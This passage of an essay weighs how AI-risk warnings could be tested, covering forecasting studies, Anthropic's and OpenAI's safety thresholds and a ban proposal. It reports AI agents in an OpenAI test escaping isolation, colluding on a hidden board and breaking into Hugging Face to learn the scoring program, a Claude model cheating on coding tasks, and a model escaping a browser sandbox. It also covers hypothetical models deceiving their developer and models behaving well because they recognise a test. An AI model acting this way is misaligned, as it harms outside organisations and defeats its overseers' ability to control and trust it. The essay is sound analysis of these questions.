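In October 2023, two years before the Mechanize essay, Barnett argued that language models had already produced evidence against MIRI. MIRI's older writings had stressed how hard it is to spell out what people value. In a 2007 thought experiment, Yudkowsky imagined asking a wish-granting machine to get your mother out of a burning building. The building explodes and throws her body clear, which fulfills the wish because it left out nearly everything you cared about.

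By 2023, anyone could describe that outcome to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, and it would reply that this was not what the person had wanted. Barnett concluded that getting a machine to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can was easier than MIRI's arguments had suggested. He thought MIRI should therefore be somewhat less pessimistic.

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger denied it. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to care about them. Bensinger had already drawn this distinction in a 2013 essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, and Yudkowsky later added a note to the 2007 story protesting that people were misrepresenting it. But Barnett had said explicitly that he wasn't accusing them of thinking AI would fail to understand human values. He was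 arguing that people now had something they could use as a specification of those values, and that the older writings had treated getting one as a large part of the problem.

The argument was long and mostly about what people had meant ten or fifteen years earlier. It involved at least three different claims.

| Claim | What would count against it | What language models had shown by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
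| Advanced AI won't understand what people value | A model that judges everyday cases as people do | Strong evidence against it, but MIRI denies having made the claim |
| People won't be able to give AI a usable account of their values | A model whose judgments people could safely use as the goal for a more powerful system | Some evidence against it, though nobody had tried this with a system far more capable than people |
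| AI that understands human values won't act on them | Capable models that keep to those values when it costs them something and they believe nobody is watching | Very little either way |

If MIRI had published such a table in 2010, with a probability for each line, there would have been much less to argue about. The first line would have had a low probability, so GPT-4's answers would not have counted against MIRI there. Barnett's argument would have applied to the second line, and readers could have seen how much of MIRI's overall pessimism depended on it. Because nobody had written this down, both sides could quote old essays that seemed to support them, and neither had to change its estimate.

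Lakatos's rule for judging revisions partly resolves this problem. Even if MIRI shifted its emphasis from whether AI would understand human values to whether it would care about them, the newer position could still gain support by correctly predicting something sceptics don't expect, such as that models will describe cheating as wrong and then cheat when it raises their score. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which regularly cheated on programming tasks, is one of the six cases in the appendix. A dated prediction of that behaviour would have been stronger evidence than an example collected afterwards.

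### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published its investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main aim was apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

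A warner can point out that the agents got around their isolation, worked together in large numbers and attacked an outside company without being told to. This is close to the kind of precursor sceptics had been asking for. A sceptic can reply that it was an elaborate case of reward hacking. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks from AI are those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking. People also detected and investigated the attack, as one would expect in the middle period that the essay forecasts.

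The incident weakens one of the essay's arguments. Barnett and colleagues had played down the six cases partly because such behaviour is rare, and in this test more than half the agents took part. But it was only one test, and because the agents read each other's messages, they don't provide 700 independent pieces of evidence. The incident also counts slightly against Yudkowsky and Soares's account, in which AI is first too weak to escape onto the internet and later so strong that any attack succeeds. These agents could break into a company but were far too weak to do more, which is what a gradual middle period would look like.

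Neither side seems to have said beforehand what an event like this would mean, though it would not have been hard. In 2025, a warner who put the danger at 20% could have written that AI agents had a 60% chance of attacking an outside organisation by the end of 2026 if the danger was real, and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The break-in would then have doubled her odds and raised her estimate to 33%. If no such attack had happened by the end of 2026, her estimate would have fallen to 12.5%. A sceptic who thought the event equally likely either way could have published that, and readers would have known in advance that it wouldn't change his estimate.

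### Forecasters who graded themselves

Barnett once made an exception for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, saying he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next few years. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone a few years later. The story contains many dated forecasts, some with numbers.

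In early 2026 the group graded its forecasts for 2025. Progress on the numerical measures had run at roughly 65% of the story's pace, while most of the other predictions were about on schedule. If everything else also ran at that rate, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 49, and superintelligence would arrive in spring 2029.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had never been confident about 2027. His median date was already 2028 when the story came out, and some of theirs were later. By the end of 2025 he was saying about 2030. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, and opponents treated the change as a failed prophecy, although the story's deadline was still almost two years away. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published a clarification listing what they had believed and when.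 In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier, after finding that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months.

Dates that move in both directions are a good sign, because a forecaster who always postpones the catastrophe by the same amount has stopped learning from the evidence. But by publishing its dates, the group exposed itself to newspaper reports that it had postponed them. Yudkowsky and Soares could not be the subject of such reports because their book gives no year.

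The grades mostly measure how fast AI is improving, and slower progress would delay the catastrophe in the story without making it less likely. To test the danger itself, the group would have to grade the part of *AI 2027* in which the most advanced models of 2027 deceive the company that built them and its researchers find evidence of this before the story ends. If real models reach the same abilities and researchers who look hard for such deception find none, the group should lower its estimate of the danger as well as change the date.

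## What AI forecasters, companies and campaigners have committed to in advance

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk from AI. Nearly all the questions had to have an answer by 2030.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a study in which sceptics and worried participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the worried participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, or by others in the same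 circles.

The two groups hardly persuaded each other. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, at 25%. By the end this had fallen to 20%, while the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. Each group could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The team later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

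### How much a question is worth

The researchers compared cruxes using a measure they call value of information. In their example, Alice sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. She therefore expects the answer to change her estimate by about 5.6 percentage points on average. A question that could change her estimate by 50 points is worth much less if she sees only one chance in a thousand of getting the answer that would do so.

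The actual measure uses logarithms, so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%. The uncertainty in a probability p is H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero at 0% and 100% and greatest at 50%. The value of a question is the average amount by which its answer would reduce this uncertainty. With natural logarithms, Alice's uncertainty falls from 0.500 to an average of 0.490, or by about 2%. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce it to zero.

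The same formula works for the dam.

| Question | Chance of yes | Estimate now | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will mud appear, if erosion usually muddies the water? | 22% | 20% | 64% | 8% | 29% |
| Will mud appear, if erosion seldom does? | 12% | 20% | 33% | 18% | 1.4% |
| Will AI copy itself and avoid shutdown? (Alice) | 35% | 20% | 28% | 15.7% | 2.1% |

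The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. Even the strongest questions due by 2030 resembled the second dam more than the first. For the worried group, the best question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say they had halved their own estimates of the danger. It removed 2.4% of the median participant's uncertainty. For the sceptics, the best question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, which removed 1.15%. So each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. That is reasonable if those people would have good reasons, but it doesn't show what evidence would persuade them.

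The median member of each group expected that the answers to several popular questions would not change their forecast. These questions included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it.

### The best crux the two sides could share

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how far each answer would bring the two sides together. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that, outside the laboratory, leading AI models can acquire resources, avoid being deactivated, and plan effectively how to copy themselves.

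The researchers illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighted by that figure, the two possible gaps between Blake and Yael average about 21.7 points, so they can expect the answer to reduce their disagreement by about one point. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%.

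If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly will. Their disagreement is expected to narrow only because evaluators may find nothing, which would make Yael less worried. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake to a discovery. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance that evaluators would find the abilities.

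### Whether the tests are missing or people are hiding them

The participants had little reason to keep quiet, because they were anonymous in the report and the organisers wanted them to propose tests. If they still couldn't find a question that would bring the two sides much closer by 2030, people who publicly warn of catastrophe may well be right when they say there is no decisive test. Their failure to name one is then weaker evidence of cowardice or bad faith.

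People can disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe and still share a question whose answer would settle almost all of their disagreement. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, one person sees a 1% chance of catastrophe and another sees 40%, but both agree that it is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, which they will know by 2030. The institute's summary overlooks such cases when it suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no question like this, because otherwise they would already disagree less. The participants did look for one and didn't find it.

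But a test that could prove a warning wrong only has to change the warner's own mind, and the worried participants did better by that standard. For at least half of them, some question removed 5.3% or more of their uncertainty. Someone who put the risk at 25% would get about that much from a question with a one-in-five chance of lowering her estimate to 6%. The group could also name events that would greatly reassure them. The median member's estimate would drop to 2% if experts chosen by the group agreed that someone had solved, at least in theory, the problem of making AI do what people want. The group gave this only a 5% chance of happening by 2030.

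Someone who warns of catastrophe can fairly say that nothing likely to happen by 2030 would change her mind much, though she can't say that nothing ever would. Arithmetic constrains sceptics even more, because someone who puts the danger at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%.

The study may also make the available evidence look weaker than it is. It had only 22 participants, who spent about ten minutes on most forecasts, and the researchers didn't ask how several answers together would change their estimates. Five independent questions as good as Alice's, all answered no, would lower her estimate from 20% to about 5%. Real answers wouldn't be fully independent, since a model that can't acquire resources is also less likely to copy itself, but several weak tests together would still be better evidence than any one of them.

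METR's question remains open until the end of 2030, and no evaluator seems to have answered yes yet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had got around their isolation, which is a step towards the third ability. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated one of the models involved.

A "no" in 2030 could also mean that nobody knew how to check. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI classed autonomous replication among the risks that people don't yet understand well or can't test properly. Yael should lower her estimate to 19.4% only if the evaluators had tests that would probably have caught a dangerous model.

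### What Anthropic fixed in advance and then dropped

AI companies have also published thresholds, but these determine when a company should act, not what would prove its warnings wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company was to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

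Anthropic defined the safeguards for its second and third safety levels in detail but left the stricter safeguards for the fourth level and above largely undefined. It hoped to define them once it knew more about what models at those levels could do. It also kept the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0, the company dropped the commitment to pause on its own. It still lists the safeguards that each level of capability calls for, but as a recommendation to the whole industry. The company now sets public goals for itself and grades its own progress. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

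Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: the political climate had turned against regulation, one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone, and the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. The third matters most for anyone who wants warners to name tests. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either.

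Failing a quick test is good evidence that a model isn't dangerous, because a model that doesn't know basic biology can't be much help with a biological weapon. Once every new model passes, harmless or not, passing is almost no evidence of danger. Anthropic therefore supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A company that sets a danger threshold for a fast-changing technology needs a test it can finish before the next model is released.

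Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version at Anthropic, was franker in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls so far.

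In the dam example, this is an operator who must empty the reservoir whenever his own employee reports mud. Karnofsky's solution was to remove the automatic requirement so that the employee could report honestly. The operator could instead keep the requirement and let the state inspectorate read the gauge. Karnofsky also wants outside reviewers, but he says it is hard to find people who have no ties to the company and can be trusted with its secrets. Anthropic's estimates may become more honest, but until it finds such reviewers, nobody outside the company can hold it to a pause.

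Karnofsky also feared that a company that paused alone would seem to be crying wolf. In May 2025 Anthropic had introduced its third level of safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected this uncertainty to last a long time, and thought a pause during it would convince nobody. This is the reputational fear from the economists' models with a policy reason added, since a ridiculed warning could also make regulation harder to get later.

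He did think a pause could be right in some circumstances, and he has a private document describing them. He said he might publish a version of it, but he had little confidence that he could define the circumstances well enough to commit to them. The document helps him think, but nobody else can use it to check his judgment because he can rewrite it at any time. He could deposit a sealed copy, as described earlier for secret tests.

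Critics of the change make a strong point that Anthropic dropped the commitment before it could become difficult to keep. Karnofsky says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, but he argues that revising the commitment at the last moment would have sent a worse message. Both points can be true, and both suggest that a company should specify at the outset what would justify weakening its thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026, so anyone who wants to hold the company to a promise has to note which version it was in.

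### When OpenAI could not rule out a critical capability

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, with two thresholds called High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

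OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" that its coming model, Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, and on 1 September the company decided that it did.

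The cost-loss rule can justify acting on a danger that nobody can rule out, but OpenAI did not say what result would have ruled this one out. The definition requires success against "many" systems but doesn't specify how many, how long a model may try or how much computing power it may use.

OpenAI gave its evidence along with the decision. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws, and while taking it the model found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

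These results are impressive and make the designation easy to believe, but someone still had to decide that they amounted to "many" critical systems. A stated test could have reduced the need for judgment. Suppose OpenAI had said in July that a Critical model should be able to break at least 30% of well-protected systems, and had asked an outside body to choose ten. A Critical model would have had less than a 3% chance of failing on all ten, provided that the systems were independent and the testers got the model to perform at its best. If Astra had failed on all ten, OpenAI could have said that it had ruled the danger out.

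OpenAI made the decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, oversees the process and recommends safeguards. The company planned to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing, but its September announcement doesn't name any outside body that had a say in the designation.

The result slowed OpenAI down in this case, so few people would suspect it of bending the rules in its own favour, though a cynic might see the result as advertising. The problem would be greater if a company decided that its model fell just short of a threshold, because outsiders could not tell whether it had judged the model fairly or in its own interest.

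OpenAI also judged its own safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. The announcement doesn't give a refusal rate that would have been too low for release, so readers can't tell whether Astra could have failed.

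Even so, the threshold had an effect. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down by a significant amount on its own because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Whether this refutes him depends on what he meant by "significant", which he did not quantify, and on how much of the delay was due to the break-in at Hugging Face.

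### A ban that ends when scientists and the public agree

Campaigners have proposed a different kind of trigger, a set of conditions for lifting a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

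The signatories have said what would end the precaution, which many people who warn of catastrophe never do. But they don't say who would judge whether either condition has been met. "Scientific consensus" could mean a vote of AI researchers, a report from national academies or a panel that governments appoint, and the choice could decide the result. A panel made up of the FRI study's 11 worried participants would give a median estimate of 20% for the probability of catastrophe by 2100, while a panel of its 11 sceptics would give 0.12%.

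Even the sceptics might refuse to certify that superintelligence was safe. Many of them thought their own risk estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." If "safely" means without any chance of disaster, no evidence could satisfy the condition because, as Harvey Brooks argued, an event cannot be proved impossible. The signatories would need to state an acceptable level of risk, and although they all support a ban today, they might disagree about whether that level is one in a thousand or one in a million.

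Public support is easier to measure but just as open to dispute. Pollsters can get different answers depending on whether they ask about superintelligence that cures diseases or superintelligence that might escape control. The statement also doesn't specify which countries' publics count, although people in every country would bear the risk.

The best defence of the wording is that nobody yet knows what good evidence of safety would look like. If the signatories had written a technical test in 2025, it might have become outdated, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did, and companies could have trained their models to pass it. The signatories relied instead on the judgment of future scientists, which allows for methods that don't exist yet. The worried participants in the FRI study similarly said they would learn most from other researchers changing their minds.

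The condition about public support needs a different defence because it isn't a claim about evidence. Even if scientists agreed that the risk was one in a million, people could still object to a few companies taking it on their behalf, and no experiment could answer that objection.

A short statement also has to attract signatures, and details would have divided people who agreed on the main point, as they would have on the swine flu committee. A call for a law can reasonably leave the details to lawmakers. This defence gets weaker as a ban gets closer. If the conditions for lifting the ban are still vague when governments start writing it, supporters could keep it forever by calling every consensus too narrow, and companies could end it early by citing a friendly panel.

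The scientific condition is not especially hard to make usable. For one of their own definitions, Rosenberg and colleagues would ask a standing panel of economists whether AI had surpassed people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work, and would count the answer as yes if more than 60% agreed. Lawmakers could likewise have several national academies choose a panel of scientists, ask it every year whether the risk was below a stated level, and require a two-thirds majority in two successive years. The academies should choose the panel before anyone has a system they want it to approve. For the second condition, lawmakers could hold a referendum or a set of polls with fixed wording.
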